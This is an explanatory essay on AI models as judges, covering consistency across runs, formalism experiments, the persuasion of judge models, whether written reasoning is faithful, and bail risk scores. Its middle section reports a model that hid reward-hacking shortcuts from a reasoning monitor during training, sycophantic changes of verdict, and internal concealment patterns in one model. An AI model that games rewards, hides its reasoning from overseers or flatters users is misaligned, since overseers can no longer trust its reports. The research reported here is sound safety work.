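A majority vote also hides how close the question was, because 3–2 and 5–0 results produce the same output. When an appeal court splits 2–1, it publishes the dissent, so readers know the case was hard. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams ran each prompt 100 times because they consider the distribution of replies more useful evidence than a single "best" reply. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise argues that lawyers and judges can measure a model's uncertainty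 and use it to decide when to be sceptical.

In a hard case, the judge could learn that 14 of 20 runs favoured the tenant and read the strongest reasoning on each side. If the runs disagreed about whether a text message counts as written notice, the judge would know which point needs a decision. This takes longer than reading one draft, so it makes most sense where the runs disagree.

The split among the 20 runs doesn't measure the probability that the tenant is right, so a judge still has to read the file even when all 20 favor the tenant. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 93 further contract questions, sending 12 requests per question in four different forms. The model gave the same answer all 12 times on 76 questions, and six of those answers were wrong.

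## A language model decides an appeal once given to federal judges

Even when a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs, a judge doesn't know which features of the case produced it. Researchers can find out by changing one feature at a time and comparing the results. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, while the judges' changed with how sympathetic the defendant was.

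### One appeal in four versions

The appeal comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, had given substantial support to the Bosnian Serb army, whose operations targeted Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The main question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his support at the crimes themselves.

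Spamann and Klöhn (2016) wrote four versions of this case for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision that held specific direction unnecessary, which favoured affirming the conviction. Others received one that held it necessary, which favoured reversing. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgment described the same conduct for both men, so their characters should not have affected the result.

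Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide by legal rules and precedents alone. Legal realists believe that judges also respond to morality, policy and their feelings about the parties, and many think some of this is desirable. In Spamann and Klöhn's study, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors they surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

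Law students did the opposite. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 students from elite US law schools responded to the precedent but not to the defendant's character. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) accordingly argues that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to apply to actual courts.

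### What GPT-4o decided

Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and asked for a decision with a paragraph of reasons. They ran each version 25 times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some variation. The table gives the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction, worked out from the counts, differences and regression results in their paper:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
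|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most, by 60 percentage points, in the first row, where following the precedent meant upholding the conviction of a sympathetic man. In the other three rows, they differed by at most 16 points.

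Averaged over both defendants, GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent favoured affirming and 76% when it favoured reversing. The defendant's character made a difference of only 6 points, which was not statistically significant and went against the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran therefore call GPT-4o a formalist. The label is a little generous, because GPT-4o still affirmed in 38 of the 50 runs where the precedent pointed to reversal. They suspect a bias towards affirming, since most real appeals fail. (The tribunal could depart from either precedent, so affirming was not necessarily a legal error.)

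### Few judges and one old model

The four groups were very small, with only 31 judges among them. The percentages in the table are consistent with a first group of ten judges, four of whom affirmed. If two more had affirmed, the 60-point gap would have been 40 points. However, a larger experiment supports the finding that precedent hardly mattered. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent.

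GPT-4o's 100 decisions show how one model varies at random. They resemble one person's repeated answers to the same question, not the votes of 100 judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, although the overall pattern held.

GPT-4o also worked from different documents than the judges did. The trial judgment averaged about 229,000 tokens and GPT-4o could take in only 128,000, so it first summarized the judgment and the precedent. The judges had the full texts but less than an hour to use them. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, so the analysis uses corrected votes for them. With more time, the judges might also have paid more attention to the precedent.

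The experiment also assumes that the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent, though no judge gave this as a reason.

### Telling the model to decide differently

GPT-4o's formalism was hard to change with instructions. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, its output mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but rejected that work as an excuse for war crimes. Precedent no longer affected its decisions, so the instruction made it less formalist without making it more sympathetic.

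Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of those judges would affirm Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. As a realist, it used policy arguments to explain why the precedent was right.

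GPT-4o treated the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants differently only when it was asked, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been correct. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges' behaviour, but they also report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of the judges' pattern.

They then tried other models and temperatures. Of 14 further set-ups, 12 came closer to the students than to the judges, and only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents, was closer to the students but still differed from them by 33 points on average, compared with about 59 points from the judges.

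Four of the eight set-ups that used the full documents did respond to the defendant's character, though one responded in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues about character. This is doubtful, because those cues were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o had received word for word.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case more typical for an American judge than a war crimes appeal. A passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

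Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

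The judges chose the legally correct state only 52% of the time, and sympathy had no detectable effect, so the earlier result doesn't show that sympathy generally sways judges. When Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*, it chose the correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because more of them happened to get the difficult versions. Their figure rises to 61% if every version counts equally, as it did for GPT-5.

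GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, for a score of 50%. A lawyer who knew this pattern could have predicted all its answers, and a court that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed the result of every Wyoming case. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner recommends that parties who expect AI to help decide a dispute consider agreeing on a "model of record" in advance.

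The judges applied the cap less often than the law required, in 31% of their cases rather than 46%. Posner and Saran think many of them considered it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two thirds. South Dakota's standard was also open to argument. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. Posner and Saran are not sure this was wrong. If it wasn't, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with their reading of the standard. Wyoming's rule is not open to argument in this way, yet only about a third of the few judges it required to apply the cap against a sympathetic plaintiff did so.

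### How much a better advocate helps

The experiments so far kept the quality of the lawyers' arguments the same, but Suttle and Lillis varied it, using their 15 split appeals. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Twenty set-ups of various models acted as judges. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each by a different advocate.

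Chance determined which advocate argued for which party. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate should therefore have won about half of its trials. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, which is the distance between 75% and 50%. Converted back into win rates, the results for six of the judge models look like this:

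| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate, average pair | Most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% |

Some of this is chance. With about 100 trials per pair, even if the judge model decided at random, whichever advocate won more often would win about 54% of the time. But the effect of good advocacy was statistically significant in all 20 set-ups.

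GPT-5 nano changed its decision most often when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, so it probably could not tell the better argument from the worse. Its low figures are therefore not a sign of independent judgment. Larger models seem to have resisted for a better reason. In another test, each model decided a case from the facts alone and then, in a fresh prompt, saw the facts again with an argument for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, compared with 82% for GPT-5 nano and 93% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B.

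Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides much more often, in 55% of trials, when the prompt also contained its own first answer, as it would in a continuing chat. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A judge who objects to a chatbot's draft and gets a revised one has therefore learned little about whether the objection was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed sides in only about 10% of trials.

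### The party with the weaker advocate

Suppose a landlord's lawyer drafts arguments with GPT-5.1 and the tenant has only GPT-4o. If their dispute is as close as these appeals and each side would otherwise win half the time, the tenant's chance of winning falls to about 27% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge and about 10% when DeepSeek's chat model is. The arguments should matter less in easy cases, but Suttle and Lillis did not test any.

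Giving the weaker advocate better material did not eliminate the stronger one's advantage. In half of the trials, the advocates received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The stronger advocate still won 75% of the most unequal contests when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 91% when DeepSeek's model was. When an advocate model competed against itself, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the trials. The legal content therefore matters somewhat, but a tenant who knows the right arguments could still lose because of how she presents them.

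Judge models and people also disagree on which arguments are weak. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and disagreed with each other on 80. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The Qwen3 models also favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A lawyer who knows which model a court uses could tailor arguments to it, but a person without a lawyer is unlikely to know that this is possible.

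A better lawyer also helps in front of a human judge. Suttle and Lillis did not measure by how much, so their results can't show whether AI would make the inequality worse. The ideal score is above zero, because the right to a hearing means little if no argument could change the judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis consider the acceptable amount of influence a political question. A court could give both parties the same drafting tool, which would remove the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, but a party with a good lawyer would still have an advantage over a party without one.

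### Whether a stricter judge is a better one

The case for strict judging is that people can plan around rules and that a defendant's liberty should not depend on whether the judge likes him. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties, and that politicians and the public expect this too. By that standard, GPT-4o handled Horvat's appeal better than the judges did. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characters, so a reader could not have known that character mattered.

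Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o is the better judge. They argue that it decided like the students, so anyone who prefers it must also think law students would make better judges than experienced professionals. That doesn't quite follow, because experience could make judges better at running trials and assessing witnesses and still leave them more inclined to favour a likeable defendant.

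Their argument from legal realism is stronger. No legislature can foresee every case, and judges who bend a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result may help keep the law acceptable. For example, some judges avoided the damages cap when they decided the accident case in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. These judges shared an objection to such caps that fourteen state supreme courts have accepted, while GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the case materials required it.

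But the Kansas court gave its reasons openly, and realism is easier to defend when judges do that. If a trial judge finds that Nebraska law applies because she disapproves of the cap, but never mentions the cap, the driver has nothing to challenge on appeal, even though he would have to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself.

Posner and Saran suspect that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story", the legal reasons that judges give in published opinions. If so, training a model on more opinions would not teach it when experienced judges depart from a rule, because judges rarely say so in their opinions. A model could still follow an explicit instruction about when to make exceptions, but somebody would have to write that instruction and take responsibility for it.

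### Consistent rulings that people may not accept

Even if strict consistency is desirable, people may not accept it from a machine. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that consistency makes AI welcome for tasks with clear rules and checkable results, but unwelcome for decisions that require value judgments. In surveys they collected from other organisations, 79% of lawyers used language models, but 96% of legal professionals thought letting AI represent clients in court would go too far. Among the public, 70% supported AI in auxiliary roles, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions.

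These surveys are good evidence that people distinguish between AI helping judges and AI deciding cases. They are weaker evidence that consistency is why, since people might object to a machine judge's mistakes or to the lack of anyone to blame. Zhang and Xu cite one of the main figures, 35% trust, as a sign of resistance to AI in judicial decisions, but in their own table they describe it as trust in the judicial system. They also cite a more relevant experiment with 1,800 participants, who preferred judges relying on their expertise alone.

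In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that in close cases that could go either way, he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". This preference has little to do with accuracy. To learn whether the public shares it, researchers could show people identical rulings, attribute some to a judge and others to an AI system, and separately vary how consistent each one's earlier rulings had been.

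## Whether a model's written reasons show what decided its answer

People can argue about a ruling only if they know the reasons for it. A tenant who is told only that she has lost her deposit can't tell whether the judge misread a date, applied a repealed deadline or didn't believe her. If the judge writes that the landlord sent the list of damage on day 28, she can produce the envelope, postmarked on day 40, and a higher court can correct the mistake.

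Language models write reasons of this kind fluently, but the reasons may have little to do with what produced the answer. If someone corrects the date and runs the model again, it may still favour the landlord because of something that was not in its written reasons.

### Why courts give reasons

In Europe, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that judges must support their verdicts with reasons and disclose all relevant documents in the court's hands. No case law yet clarifies what this means for courts that use AI, so a party can't be sure of getting the prompt that a judge typed. (European Union law adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI.)

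Metikoš and van Domselaar give two kinds of argument for letting people contest a decision: that it corrects errors, and that it respects people's dignity whether or not the result changes. A plausible but false explanation serves both purposes badly, because it leads the tenant to challenge the wrong mistake and denies her a true account of why she lost.

Having to write reasons also constrains the judge. If she leans towards the landlord but cannot find a lawful ground for that result when she drafts the judgment, she has to change her mind. Writing reasons can constrain her in this way only while she can still change the decision.

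A language model computes each token from the text so far, so if a prompt asks for the winner first and the reasons second, the written reasons can't have influenced the choice of winner. A court that wants the reasons to influence the choice should at least ask for them first.

### What a model writes before it answers

Many recent models write working notes, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. They then compute the answer from both the prompt and the notes, so the notes can affect the result. When such a model drafts a judgment, it writes the judgment's reasons separately, after the notes, and the two may differ.

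A judge may see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can leave out a remark that would have made the judge suspicious. In the forum post *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a developer complains that Google replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a summary.

Even complete notes can omit what decided the answer, because the network does a lot of computation for every token and none of it appears in the notes. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes research by Emmons and colleagues that found written reasoning more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A model may not need notes to decide a deposit dispute with one date and one deadline. It could settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, and the notes would then reveal little. Notes are probably better evidence in a dispute with several deadlines and exceptions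 that the model has to work through in writing.

Two of the legal experiments described earlier suggest that a model's stated reasons may not show what decided its answer. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o could argue like a realist without deciding differently, so the philosophy it was told to adopt seems to have shaped the wording more than the result. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, swapping the order of the two parties sometimes changed the winner. A competent draft would not give that order as a reason, so if the order did tip the balance, the draft would have to present some other ground, which a judge could find sound. Neither experiment was designed to measure faithfulness, though, and a model that gives good reasons for a result it reached partly by chance may still have stated the law correctly.

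### The training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a training run in which a model's written reasoning could directly affect its score. Google tracked signs that the model was taking shortcuts and how often it mentioned those shortcuts. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model that should learn to decide cases might instead find a phrase in the file that gives away the original ruling.

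*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for those terms would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

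To estimate roughly how the two changes combine, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start, 11 of them without mentioning it. If the total grew in line with the signs in its solutions, the model would take 126 shortcuts on the same tasks at the end, 46 of them without mentioning it. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of about 10% compared with the 61% drop in the vocabulary.

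Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so if a model's score falls when its reasoning mentions shortcuts, the model can either stop taking them or stop writing about them. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so these percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself or provide an estimate for legal work. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Its reasoning remained useful for finding shortcuts, but the absence of any mention had become much weaker evidence that there were none.

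A company that builds a drafting tool for courts could create the same problem. Suppose it pays lawyers to grade the tool's reasoning, and they mark down every passage that mentions a party's nationality. After training on those grades, the tool mentions nationality less often. The company could truthfully tell a court that mentions had fallen by 61%, even if nationality affected as many results as before, or more. A court that treats written reasons as evidence of what decided an answer should therefore ask whether the developer trained the tool on grades of its reasoning.

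Other developers have this problem too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of that company's August risk report, lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among its topics. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because a test for it did not exist. Innocent-looking reasoning is less reassuring when a model can control what it writes, though this ability doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* accepts that the company must prepare for losing the ability to monitor models through their reasoning.

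### Explanations computed afterwards

Software can also explain an answer without relying on anything the model writes. One common method measures how much each input affects the answer. Suppose a model gives the tenant an 80% chance of winning. The software deletes the sentence stating that the landlord sent the list on day 40, and the chance falls to 45%. It restores that sentence and deletes the one about the tenant's red car, and the chance is 79%. It then reports an importance of 35 points for the date and 1 point for the car.

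This would reassure a judge that the car hardly mattered, but it doesn't show which rule the model applied to the date. A model that had learned a deadline of 35 days instead of 30 could produce the same scores. The method can also miss an important fact. If the file gives the date twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, so both will appear unimportant.

Another method builds a simple imitation of the model. The software makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's answer to each, and fits a formula with one weight per fact to those answers. The weights are easy to read, but they describe the formula rather than the model. The formula could match the model's answers on most of the copies and still misdescribe how the model decided the original case.

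A third method searches for a small change to the facts that would reverse the answer, such as "the landlord would have won if he had sent the list on day 29". This is closer to what a party needs, because it identifies a fact worth disputing. But several changes may reverse the same answer, and someone has to choose which to report. An explanation that mentions only the date can be accurate and still omit that changing the tenant's surname would also have reversed the result.

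Court systems often provide less than this. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict outcomes but cannot explain a particular prediction, offering only a general description of how it works. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to classify cases as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and its instructions also require specific reasons. Those reasons are more useful to someone contesting the result, but a language model writes them, so they may be no more faithful than any other text it writes, especially if it produces the classification first.

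Metikoš and van Domselaar also ask whether courts should prefer more interpretable systems even if they are somewhat less accurate. For risk scores, courts may lose almost no accuracy, since short formulas that anyone can recalculate did about as well as COMPAS. These formulas can't draft judgments, so a court that wants a drafting tool has to accept some uncertainty about what produced the draft.

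### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can look for the cause of an answer in the network itself. They record the numbers it computes as it processes many texts and look for a pattern that is strong when a text involves a certain concept, such as a party's nationality, and weak otherwise. They then suppress or strengthen that pattern while the network processes a new case and check whether the answer changes.

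The researchers need that last step because, without it, they know only that the network registered the party's nationality, which any model must do to repeat the facts of the case. If suppressing the pattern turns a loss into a win, they have much better evidence that nationality influenced the result.

Such work can reveal things that the written reasoning doesn't show. When Anthropic examined misbehaviour by early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found active internal patterns linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion, while the written reasoning showed nothing suspicious. But the names of these patterns are the researchers' interpretations, and a pattern they label "nationality" might also respond to foreign place names. Researchers can also miss patterns they didn't think to search for. A court that uses a commercial chatbot usually can't examine the model this way,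 because it has no access to the network's internal values.

### Whether a correct answer can lack a proper reason

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that AI would be unfit to judge even if researchers solved all these problems and could state exactly what produced every answer. The paper assumes an AI system that predicts, word for word, what a good human judge would have written, so its argument doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes.

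Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can calculate which ink marks a judge would have put on paper. A second creature, the syntax monster, predicts the same marks from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can point only to particles and the monster only to patterns. Tom could reasonably laugh and leave, because neither answer is a justification for the payment.

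A human judge may give bad reasons, but is at least trying to justify the decision. This difference wouldn't matter in a market forecast, because an economist's report also rests on causes and correlations, but people expect a judgment to be justified. According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, any AI that works from statistical correlations has the same defect as the monster, even if it is conscious or fully understands the words.

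The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that persuasive supporting arguments are enough, whatever process led to the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome in advance and several outcomes would be defensible, so the result is right partly because a proper procedure produced it. The split appeals support this point, since models wrote sound opinions for both sides of the same case, and the quality of those opinions therefore can't explain why one party should lose.

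The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that everything in such a system comes down to correlation. Some people object that human reasoning also comes down to brain activity, which has no legal meaning. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this compares the wrong levels, because conscious reasoning arises from brain activity but isn't reducible to it. A defender of AI could give a similar answer. If a model first writes that the deadline was 30 days and the list came on day 40, and its answer changes when someone edits that passage, then a legal reason helped produce the answer, even though statistics produced the words. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably regard those words as one more correlation. Experiments on faithfulness won't settle this disagreement, because it is philosophical.

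Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the argument also counts against existing practices, such as payment orders that a judge copies from software. A judge could supply the missing reasons by deciding the case from scratch, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this would make the AI's decision redundant, and that a tired or overworked judge would be tempted just to approve it. A tool that only drafts would not be redundant, however, because a judge who has already reached her own decision can still save time by using a draft that expresses it.

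### Judges also leave out what moved them

Human judges don't reveal all their reasons either. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendants' characters, although character apparently affected their decisions. Appeals may encourage such omissions, because a judge who dislikes a defendant is less likely to be reversed if she cites only the statute than if she writes that she disliked him. When a developer grades a model's written reasoning, the grading creates a similar incentive to leave out reasons that would lower the grade.

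Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that if human rulings also lack a genuine basis in reasons, that is a problem with human rulings and doesn't make AI acceptable. Juries are a harder case for this argument because they give no reasons and deliberate in secret. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the jury objection powerful but suggests that juries may not need legal reasons because they decide only questions of fact. An AI system that decided questions of fact might then be acceptable too, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to consider.

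A judge's written reasons may also be incomplete, so that possibility alone doesn't justify trusting them over a model's. But this doesn't show that the two deserve equal trust. A judge's unspoken preference affects the cases she hears, while a hidden tendency in a popular model could affect every court that uses it. A judge can also be held to her reasons in her next case, and parties can ask her to step aside if they have grounds to suspect bias.

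Some hidden influences are easier to find in a model than in a judge, because a model can decide the same case 20 times with one fact changed. A judge can't forget a case and decide it again with a different defendant, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare different judges and ended up with very small groups.

### Checks that don't depend on faithful reasons

A judge can check much of a model's draft without knowing what caused its answer. If the draft cites a precedent, she can look it up and see whether it supports the point. If the draft gives day 28 as the date the list went out, she can compare that with the postmark. She can also check whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts and law. These checks catch errors in the draft but not influences it leaves out. To detect those, she needs to rerun the model.

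In an invented version of the deposit case, the landlord sent the list on day 40. The statute's 30 days start only when the tenant gives her new address in writing, and she gave it by text message. The file also mentions that neighbours once complained about her noise, which has no legal relevance. A model favours the landlord, and its draft explains that a text message isn't written notice, so the deadline never started. The court runs three versions of the case 20 times each:

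| How the tenant gave her address | Noise complaints in the file | Runs for the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| Signed letter | Yes | 17 of 20 |
| Text message | No | 6 of 20 |

If the stated reason had decided the answer, the signed letter should have helped the tenant a great deal, because it would have started the deadline. It made almost no difference, and a difference of one run is well within random variation. Removing the complaints, which the draft never mentions, cut the landlord's wins from 18 to 6. If the complaints had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise in only about one in 4,000 such tests.

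The judge now knows she shouldn't rely on the draft, but she still doesn't know who should win. The argument about text messages could be legally correct even though it didn't determine the model's answer. She has to decide for herself whether it is correct, and if she finds for the landlord on that ground, she will be giving her own reason.

The second row also shows how a rerun can mislead. The model may respond to the form of notice when nothing else favours the landlord, but the complaints could be enough to hide that effect. A fourth version, with a signed letter and no complaints, would help separate the two effects. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A file with 50 facts has 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair 20 times would take 24,500 runs, so someone with legal knowledge has to choose which changes to test.

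The tenant is the person most likely to suspect that the noise complaints influenced the draft, so she should be able to request such a test or run it herself. She would need the prompt, the settings and access to the same version of the model. Without them, she can dispute only what the draft says about the text messages.

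## How judges respond to machine advice on pretrial release

Checks like these help only if judges carry them out, and a busy judge may accept a draft unread or ignore it. The best evidence on how judges respond to machine advice comes from bail decisions, because American courts have given judges risk scores for years and researchers can later find out which released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

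### Nine facts and a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, be arrested for a new offence, or be arrested for a new violent offence before trial. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, lists nine factors. Three describe the present: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, and whether another charge was pending at arrest. The other six are past misdemeanor convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and past sentences to incarceration.

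Each prediction uses only some of these factors. The score for missing court, for example, uses pending charges, earlier convictions and the two kinds of missed court dates, but not age. Every factor is worth a fixed number of points, and the total becomes a score from 1 to 6. The prediction for violence is instead a flag that is either present or absent. Race and gender are not inputs.

The foundation Arnold Ventures created the tool in 2013 from 1.5 million cases. APPR explains that only about half were usable because, in the rest, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

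Each local court system writes its own table for converting the scores into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to advice to release a defendant in one county and to set bail in another.

The PSA has the main safeguards that people propose for AI in court. Anyone can recalculate the score, and a judge can reject the advice and is accountable for the decision. A trial of the PSA therefore tests whether these safeguards lead to better decisions.

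### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must deposit cash bail or may leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues made the PSA's scores and recommendation available to the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides in a randomly chosen half of the hearings, and to nobody in the rest.

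Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, which they describe as the first of its kind. Software calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it:

| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
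|---|---|---|
| Signature bond advised and given | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond advised, cash bail set | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail advised and set | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail advised, signature bond given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The last row shows that the rate of agreement with a tool can overstate its influence. Commissioners who saw the advice followed it three quarters of the time, but they would have made most of those decisions anyway, as seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The overall use of cash bail was almost the same without the PSA (25.2% of cases) as with it (25.6%), so the PSA mainly changed which defendants had to pay bail.

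To judge whether the changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, which court records show. The other is imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe this second mistake directly, because that would require knowing what the person would have done on a signature bond.

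Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Since chance formed the two groups, about the same number in each, *N*, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 600 people in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, the other *N* − 600 got cash bail they didn't need. If 620 people did so in the group with the PSA, only *N* − 620 got unnecessary cash bail. The PSA therefore reduced the number of people given unnecessary cash bail by 20, a difference the researchers can calculate without knowing *N*.

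In the real data, the two groups did not differ significantly in either kind of mistake or in the total. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men with high scores.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. Commissioners responded to the scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no PSA and 45% when the commissioner had one. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance easily explains. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness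 didn't differ significantly either.

### What the missing improvement does and does not show

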